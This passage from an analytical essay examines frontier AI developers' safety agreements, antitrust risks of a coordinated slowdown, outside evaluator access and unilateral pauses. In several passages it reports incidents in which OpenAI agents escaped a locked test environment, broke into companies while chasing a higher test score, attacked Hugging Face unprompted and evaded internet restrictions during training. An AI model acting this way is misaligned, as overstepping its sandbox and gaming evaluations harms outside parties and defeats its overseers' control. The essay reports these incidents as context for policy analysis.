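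The plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports, not leaked documents. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, quotes their claim that the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". In their account, Amodei made the offer in his essay of 12 September, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis accepted it the same day. On 15 September, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on AI risks for several weeks.

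The plaintiffs also cite the dispute over a waiver, treating Amodei's request for one as a sign that the companies knew coordination was legally risky and Altman's refusal to wait as evidence of intent. If courts accept this argument, companies will have a reason not to discuss legal problems in public, which would make those problems harder to solve.

The plaintiffs object to joint restraint, in which competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes them. A company that slows down on its own has made no such agreement. The plaintiffs do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, and they accept that the companies may ask Congress for rules or an exemption.

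To win a case under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a plaintiff must show that the companies agreed on something. Endorsing an essay is weak evidence of a promise, especially since the public statements set no common speed, limit or date. Courts have held that competitors do not break Section 1 merely by watching each other and acting alike. The private talks could be stronger evidence if the companies discussed how fast each would develop new models, and not only safety methods.

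The plaintiffs must also show that they were harmed. The Legal 500 reports that another federal judge dismissed consumers' claims that Google's search agreements had held back innovation, because the consumers had no evidence that better search options would otherwise have existed. AI subscribers might find harm easier to show, since they can point to Anthropic's delay in training its next model. But they would have to show that the delay resulted from an agreement, and Anthropic could answer that it decided on the delay alone.

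In its update of 8 November, The Legal 500 reports the filing of the case but no ruling.

### Blocking safety or protecting incumbents

Competition law probably blocks less safety work than developers fear. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025 without an antitrust exemption. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller thinks existing legal routes leave more room for collective safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. The unnamed antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly rejected an exemption, though many wanted guidance. The Chamber is a business lobby and chose the contributors, so their views may not represent those of antitrust experts generally.

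Fear of a lawsuit can still stop a lawful project. The class action came six days after Amodei's essay, and even a company that wins may spend years in court. Guidance would help most with procedural rules, where the law is fairly favourable and companies mainly need reassurance. It would help less with a speed rule, because the developers' lawyers would have good reason to advise against signing.

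The opposite worry is that a safety exemption would help the leading companies limit output and keep out competitors. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for such an exemption a "ruse". A company can benefit without bad motives. As aicentral points out, a developer that helps set a safety threshold also influences whether a rival's model can reach the market. Critics have raised a similar concern about Project Glasswing, a group that Anthropic formed to find security flaws in critical infrastructure. Its members get access to a powerful model that other companies cannot use. There may be good security reasons for restricting access, but it also gives the members an advantage.

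The details of a speed rule can make it more or less like a cartel. In the example with subscriptions, customers suffer because the developers sell less and charge more. The AI Futures Project's version of a pause, which turns research compute over to customers, would lead developers to sell more and charge less in the short run, although customers would still wait longer for better models. Developers that wanted a pause for safety should be willing to leave prices out of the agreement, let an outside body decide when the pause starts and ends, and admit new companies on the same terms. A developer that insisted on controlling prices, timing or entry would give a competition authority good reason to reject the agreement.

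These conditions would not make a private pause lawful under current American law, but Congress could write them into a narrow exemption. That would be safer than a general exemption for "safety", which companies could stretch to cover almost any limit on competition. One of the Chamber's contributors warned that Congress might write rules that technology would soon make obsolete. An expiry date would reduce that risk.

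## What developers have signed, and what it cost them

Competition law makes it risky for rivals to agree to slow development, but they are fairly free to promise tests, audits and reports. Frontier developers have made several such promises since 2024. If companies refuse rules that they expect to lose from, we would expect these agreements to require little of their signatories, and the companies with the most to lose to have stayed out. The table shows how OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI responded to four agreements.

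| Agreement | Main duty | Likely cost | Signed | Stayed out | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Publish a safety framework, and stop if risks pass a limit the company has set | Small, unless the company sets a strict limit | All five | None of the five | Bad publicity |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Assess serious risks, reduce them and report to a regulator | Tests, paperwork and disclosure | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google; xAI in part | Meta | Investigation and fines under EU law |
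| White House accord, September 2026 | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Staff time and audit fees | All five, and Nvidia | None of the five | No stated penalty |
| Paris call, November 2026 | Allow independent tests, give early warnings and be able to shut models down | Tests and disclosure | OpenAI, Anthropic | Google, Meta, xAI | No stated penalty |

### Limits that each company sets for itself

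Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments at a summit in May 2024. Each promised to publish a safety framework, to state in it which risks it would find intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. The last promise could, on paper, stop a developer altogether, but each company chose its own limit and judged for itself whether it had reached that limit, so a company that never wanted to stop could set the limit high. A company could also rewrite its framework later, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate.

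Governments did not follow up the Seoul commitments with anything stronger. When they met again in Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries signed a statement on AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Olson argued in *Paris AI summit's pinky promises aren't enough to keep us safe* that governments should have turned the companies' earlier promises into legal requirements to test new systems and share the results.

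The EU's AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, and the code of practice of July 2025 gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. Under the code's safety chapter, a developer of the most capable models decides for itself in advance which risks would be unacceptable, and goes ahead with a model only if it judges that the model's risks are acceptable. It has to explain its reasoning to the EU's AI Office, which can challenge it.

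Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. xAI signed the safety chapter, which deals with catastrophic risk, but rejected the rest, complaining particularly about the copyright rules.

Refusing to sign the code did not exempt Meta from the Act, which applies to every company that offers such models in Europe. Meta has to show in some other way that it complies. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with yearly revenue of $100 billion, the maximum is $3 billion. Because developers had to comply with the Act either way, signing the code probably cost them little extra.

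### The White House accord and its deadlines

President Trump and the heads of six companies signed an accord on 29 September 2026, but no law backs it. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of its wording. Each company promised to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. It also agreed to give an internal team the power to check those controls, work with an outside auditor, and have an independent committee of its board receive the reports. The companies agreed to meet to set standards, and acknowledged that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

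The signatories left themselves a lot of freedom. They have no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, and the government announced no means of enforcement, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump called the commitments "morally binding", while Meta's CEO, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord "a start".

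Officials and the companies set some deadlines when they met on 3 December. CNA (2026) reports that by 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim to" have its board committee meet. These deadlines make it easier to see which companies have fallen behind, but they don't make the standards stricter, because each company can write its own minimum.

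The accord's requirement to hire an auditor added little to what Anthropic and OpenAI had promised 17 days earlier, when both agreed to let outside evaluators into their offices. It was probably a bigger change for companies that had made no such promise. Nvidia would lose chip sales under a cap on compute, but it had little reason to object to audits, because they don't limit how many chips developers can buy. In Gan's model, requirements of this kind lower the risk without slowing the race.

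An executive order that Trump signed in June 2026 comes closer to affecting speed. Newsday reports that it lets the federal government examine the most advanced systems for up to a month before their public release, if the developer agrees. The median lead on Epoch AI's index lasted seven weeks, so a month-long review could take up more than half of a developer's time in front. The developer can still use the model for its own research during that month, so the review delays sales more than progress.

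### The Paris call

On 9 November 2026, the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands signed a declaration with ten AI companies. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. They promised to disclose their models' capabilities and risks, allow some independent testing, and shut systems down when something goes badly wrong. Tests should cover malicious use and loss of control, and non-sensitive results should go into a public directory. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or penalties.

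Google, Meta, and the American and Chinese governments had not signed the declaration when BetaKit reported on it. BetaKit gives no reason for the companies' absence. Meta may have stayed out because a developer cannot shut down a model whose weights it has published, although Mistral and Black Forest Labs also publish weights and they signed. This would not explain Google's absence, since Google keeps its best models closed. Both companies may also have been unwilling to back a foreign initiative that the American government had not joined, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were willing. Fear of punishment is an unlikely reason, since the declaration sets no penalties.

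### Two calls for a slower race

In the *Pacing the Frontier* letter of July 2026, many employees of the companies that signed these agreements urged the American government to support an international framework that could slow AI development. None of the agreements includes such a framework. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who signed the letter, compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Another signatory, Alex Zhao, compared the AI race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

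The letter requires no sacrifice from the companies, because their employees cannot commit them to anything. But according to Axios, Altman told reporters that OpenAI itself had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need for a slowdown with White House officials.

Amodei went further in his September essay by making a commitment and proposing a plan. He wrote that calls for a pause had made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He changed his mind about slowing down partly because AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, as it was helping to build its own successors. The other reason was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being instructed to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet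 and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

His plan has three steps:

1. Each developer gives outside evaluators lasting access, much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety practices.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
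3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei argues that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Such a slowdown would be a proportional rule. He thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wants companies to set voluntary standards, because laws take time, and that he expects this to go better once evaluators can verify what each company does.

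Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone, and Altman said OpenAI would match it. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Hassabis expressed support, but neither endorsement included a promise to admit evaluators. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the full plan. No developer committed to a common limit on speed.

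The US and Chinese governments were less welcoming. In Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump responds to the proposed slowdown by saying "whoever wins AI wins", and Beijing says the proposal comes from a "Cold War playbook". But the two countries later set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed as a step towards wider cooperation.

Musk's support was heavily qualified. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought research was unlikely to slow down but companies could choose not to release what they built. Withholding releases might protect the public from misuse for a while, but hiding new capabilities from rivals could make an agreement on the pace of development harder to keep, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

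### Evaluators begin work

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had begun working inside the company. They have company laptops and desks, and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customers' data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require METR to remove narrowly defined kinds of information, but METR can publicly object to a removal without revealing what was removed.

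Those terms followed a dispute. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about what evaluators could not see.

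Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom than METR. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's permission to publish. A middle tier, still in development, would let evaluators publish without permission but give them less access than METR has.

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds its models' architecture from evaluators because it worries about leaks, as they may also work for its competitors. The METR team therefore works in private, and even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work. Evaluators are also barred from owning shares in Anthropic or depending on it financially.

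The blogger thezvi thinks the developers are doing something good but have not delivered the employee-like access they promised. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own reviewers, so they might not pick a strict one. In mid-October, OpenAI had promised evaluators of its own but did not yet have them, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

Evaluators with this much access could help enforce a speed rule, but by December the developers had not agreed on any limit for them to check. On pacing, METR could at most verify the promises that Anthropic had made on its own.

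### Stopping alone

OpenAI's first pause followed the attack on Hugging Face in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a locked test environment and broke into at least two companies while trying to score higher on a test. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause training. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI describes a two-week pause in the training that prepares its latest models for release, and says it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

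The September pause began after an agent got around restrictions on internet access during training, according to the Press Trust of India. This time, OpenAI set no end date. It said it would resume when it was confident in its additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported.

Neither pause is good evidence that OpenAI would hold back for the sake of an agreement. A company whose systems have just attacked outsiders has to find out what went wrong, and it risks lawsuits and worse accidents if it continues. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), but it had had incidents too. The two companies may have stopped at similar times because they had similar problems.

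Anthropic's delay in training its next model is different because no incident caused it. The company moved the start of pretraining from November 2026 to January 2027 to better protect the model's weights and improve the model's behaviour, and it will wait longer if it is not satisfied by then. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that dozens of technical staff, mainly from the teams that train and run models, have moved to safety and related work, and that more than 100 others are following. The company has also held back general releases of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse.

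Anthropic is also trying out a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable, although it may use it for safety work. Amodei said the wait could grow longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). The current wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days he wants the law to require, so it is more useful for learning how a waiting period works than for slowing AI development.

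Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. As a rough guide, arriving six weeks late in Gan's model of three equal developers lowers a developer's chance of winning from 33.3 to about 31.0 percent. Anthropic could lose less than this, because it is continuing smaller research projects that will recover part of the lost time. It could also lose more, because many of the people who have moved to safety work will not be improving the next model when training begins.

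Google evidently kept releasing models after OpenAI's September pause. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four Gemini 4 models that Google released between mid-October and 18 November. These releases are evidence that OpenAI's pause did not stop Google's sales, but much weaker evidence about its effect on Google's research, because Google had probably done most of the training for those models before the pause. Google also could not have been responding to Anthropic's delay, which became public only on 30 November.

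### Asking to be regulated

A developer can also support a law that would bind both it and its rivals. It then has less reason to fear being the only company to hold back, because its rivals cannot avoid the law by refusing to sign. Amodei writes that Anthropic helped pass California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and, in early 2026, Illinois's SB 315. He describes all three as transparency laws, meaning that they require developers to disclose how they manage risks and to report serious incidents, but do not limit how fast developers work.

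These laws would have cost Anthropic little, since it already published much of this information. California can fine a developer at most $1 million for each violation of SB 53, a tiny sum for a company that spends billions on compute. thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance document for SB 53 separate from its scaling policy. He worries that a company could satisfy the law with a document that doesn't guide how it runs its business.

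California's SB 813, as State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would let private bodies approved by the state certify AI developers, and certified developers would gain a defence against some lawsuits. That defence is a kind of side payment, which might attract companies that would otherwise refuse outside checks. But people harmed by AI systems would bear the cost, because they would find it harder to win compensation. Amodei opposes such a trade in federal law. He wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they have followed every safety rule, and he would leave states free to pass stricter rules in most areas.

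The principles for legislation that Amodei published in November would burden Anthropic much more than the transparency laws. Developers would have to observe the waiting period, which a regulator could extend, and assess risks when they start training a frontier model, when they first use it internally, and before they release it. A regulator could stop a developer from training or releasing a model if its safety and security did not match its capabilities. The waiting period and the power to stop training are speed rules, which would hold back whichever company was ahead.

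OpenAI answered within hours with its own proposal. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI system may become, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Both companies therefore support some limit on capabilities, but they propose different ones. Like the three developers that could choose between a proportional rule and a compromise, they might each hold out for their preferred version and end up with neither.

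A company loses nothing by supporting a law that has no chance of passing. Duball reported in September that Trump still opposed federal legislation and that Congress was at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson said an earlier congressional report on AI had been "rendered obsolete" by the speed of technological change. In those conditions, a developer that secretly disliked strict rules could have praised them safely. Spending money on the campaign, as Anthropic has promised to do, is better evidence that a developer wants the rules to pass.

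### Who accepted a loss

None of the four agreements sets a common limit on the speed of development. The Seoul commitments and the EU code could stop a developer, but only at a level of risk it has chosen itself. The White House accord and the Paris call require checks on what developers build, which a developer can pass without slowing down. Underdal's law would predict this for agreements that need the consent of the least willing company.

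Developers made their largest visible sacrifices on their own. Anthropic gave up at least six weeks of pretraining, and OpenAI twice stopped some of its most valuable work, while the accord calls for auditors and committee meetings. A company acting alone can choose a delay it can tolerate and end it if a rival gets too far ahead, so these examples may not refute the complaint that no company can slow down by itself. A binding agreement would remove that freedom, and no developer has shown that it would give up its lead for a year.

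Developers may not have signed a speed rule because of the legal risk, rather than because they expected to lose by it. A joint promise to slow down might be illegal in the United States, and subscribers have already sued four of the companies over an alleged pact to do so. A developer that would gladly sign such a promise could be staying silent on its lawyers' advice.

Some of the developers likely to lose from these agreements signed them, and others did not. Meta, which publishes model weights and would find it harder than most to make a safety case, signed neither the EU code nor the Paris call. Several small companies signed the Paris call, although fixed costs weigh most on companies their size. The call had no timetable or penalties, so they may not have expected those costs to be high. The White House accord isn't evidence either way, because none of the six companies had much to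 lose from it.

### Why they signed

One explanation is publicity. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published his September essay, and some readers took it for marketing. Publicity explains his November essay less well, because Anthropic had already raised $81.3 billion and listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November, so shareholders could punish it when it announced the delay. But a reputation for safety is valuable in other ways. Amodei writes that many people joined the company because it was known for some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the employers they turned down why. If careful behaviour attracts the best researchers, the company recovers part of what it gives up.

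Companies may also sign to avoid stricter checks by governments. Governments have less reason to impose these if companies already check themselves, and the accord's wording about future laws shows that its signatories had considered that such checks might come. Lawsuits may have been the more immediate worry. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus about "significant and unpredictable legal claims". A company can more easily argue that it took reasonable care if it can show a court its auditor's reports.

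The third explanation is that the people who run these companies are afraid of what they are building. Anthropic's delay is the best evidence for this, because no accident or legal demand prompted it. Fear would also explain why OpenAI and Anthropic signed all four agreements while Meta signed two, if their leaders are more worried than Meta's. But the companies that talk most about the danger also have the most to gain from a reputation for taking it seriously, so the publicity explanation fits the same signatures nearly as well.

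Five companies and four agreements are too few to tell these motives apart. The companies' choices also weren't independent. Five rivals signed the accord on the same day beside the president, and any that refused would have stood out. In early December 2026, two of the agreements were less than three months old and the accord's first deadline had not arrived, so no company had yet faced a choice between honoring a promise in those two agreements and keeping up with a rival. Anthropic will face such a choice in January, when it must decide whether its next model is safe enough to start training.
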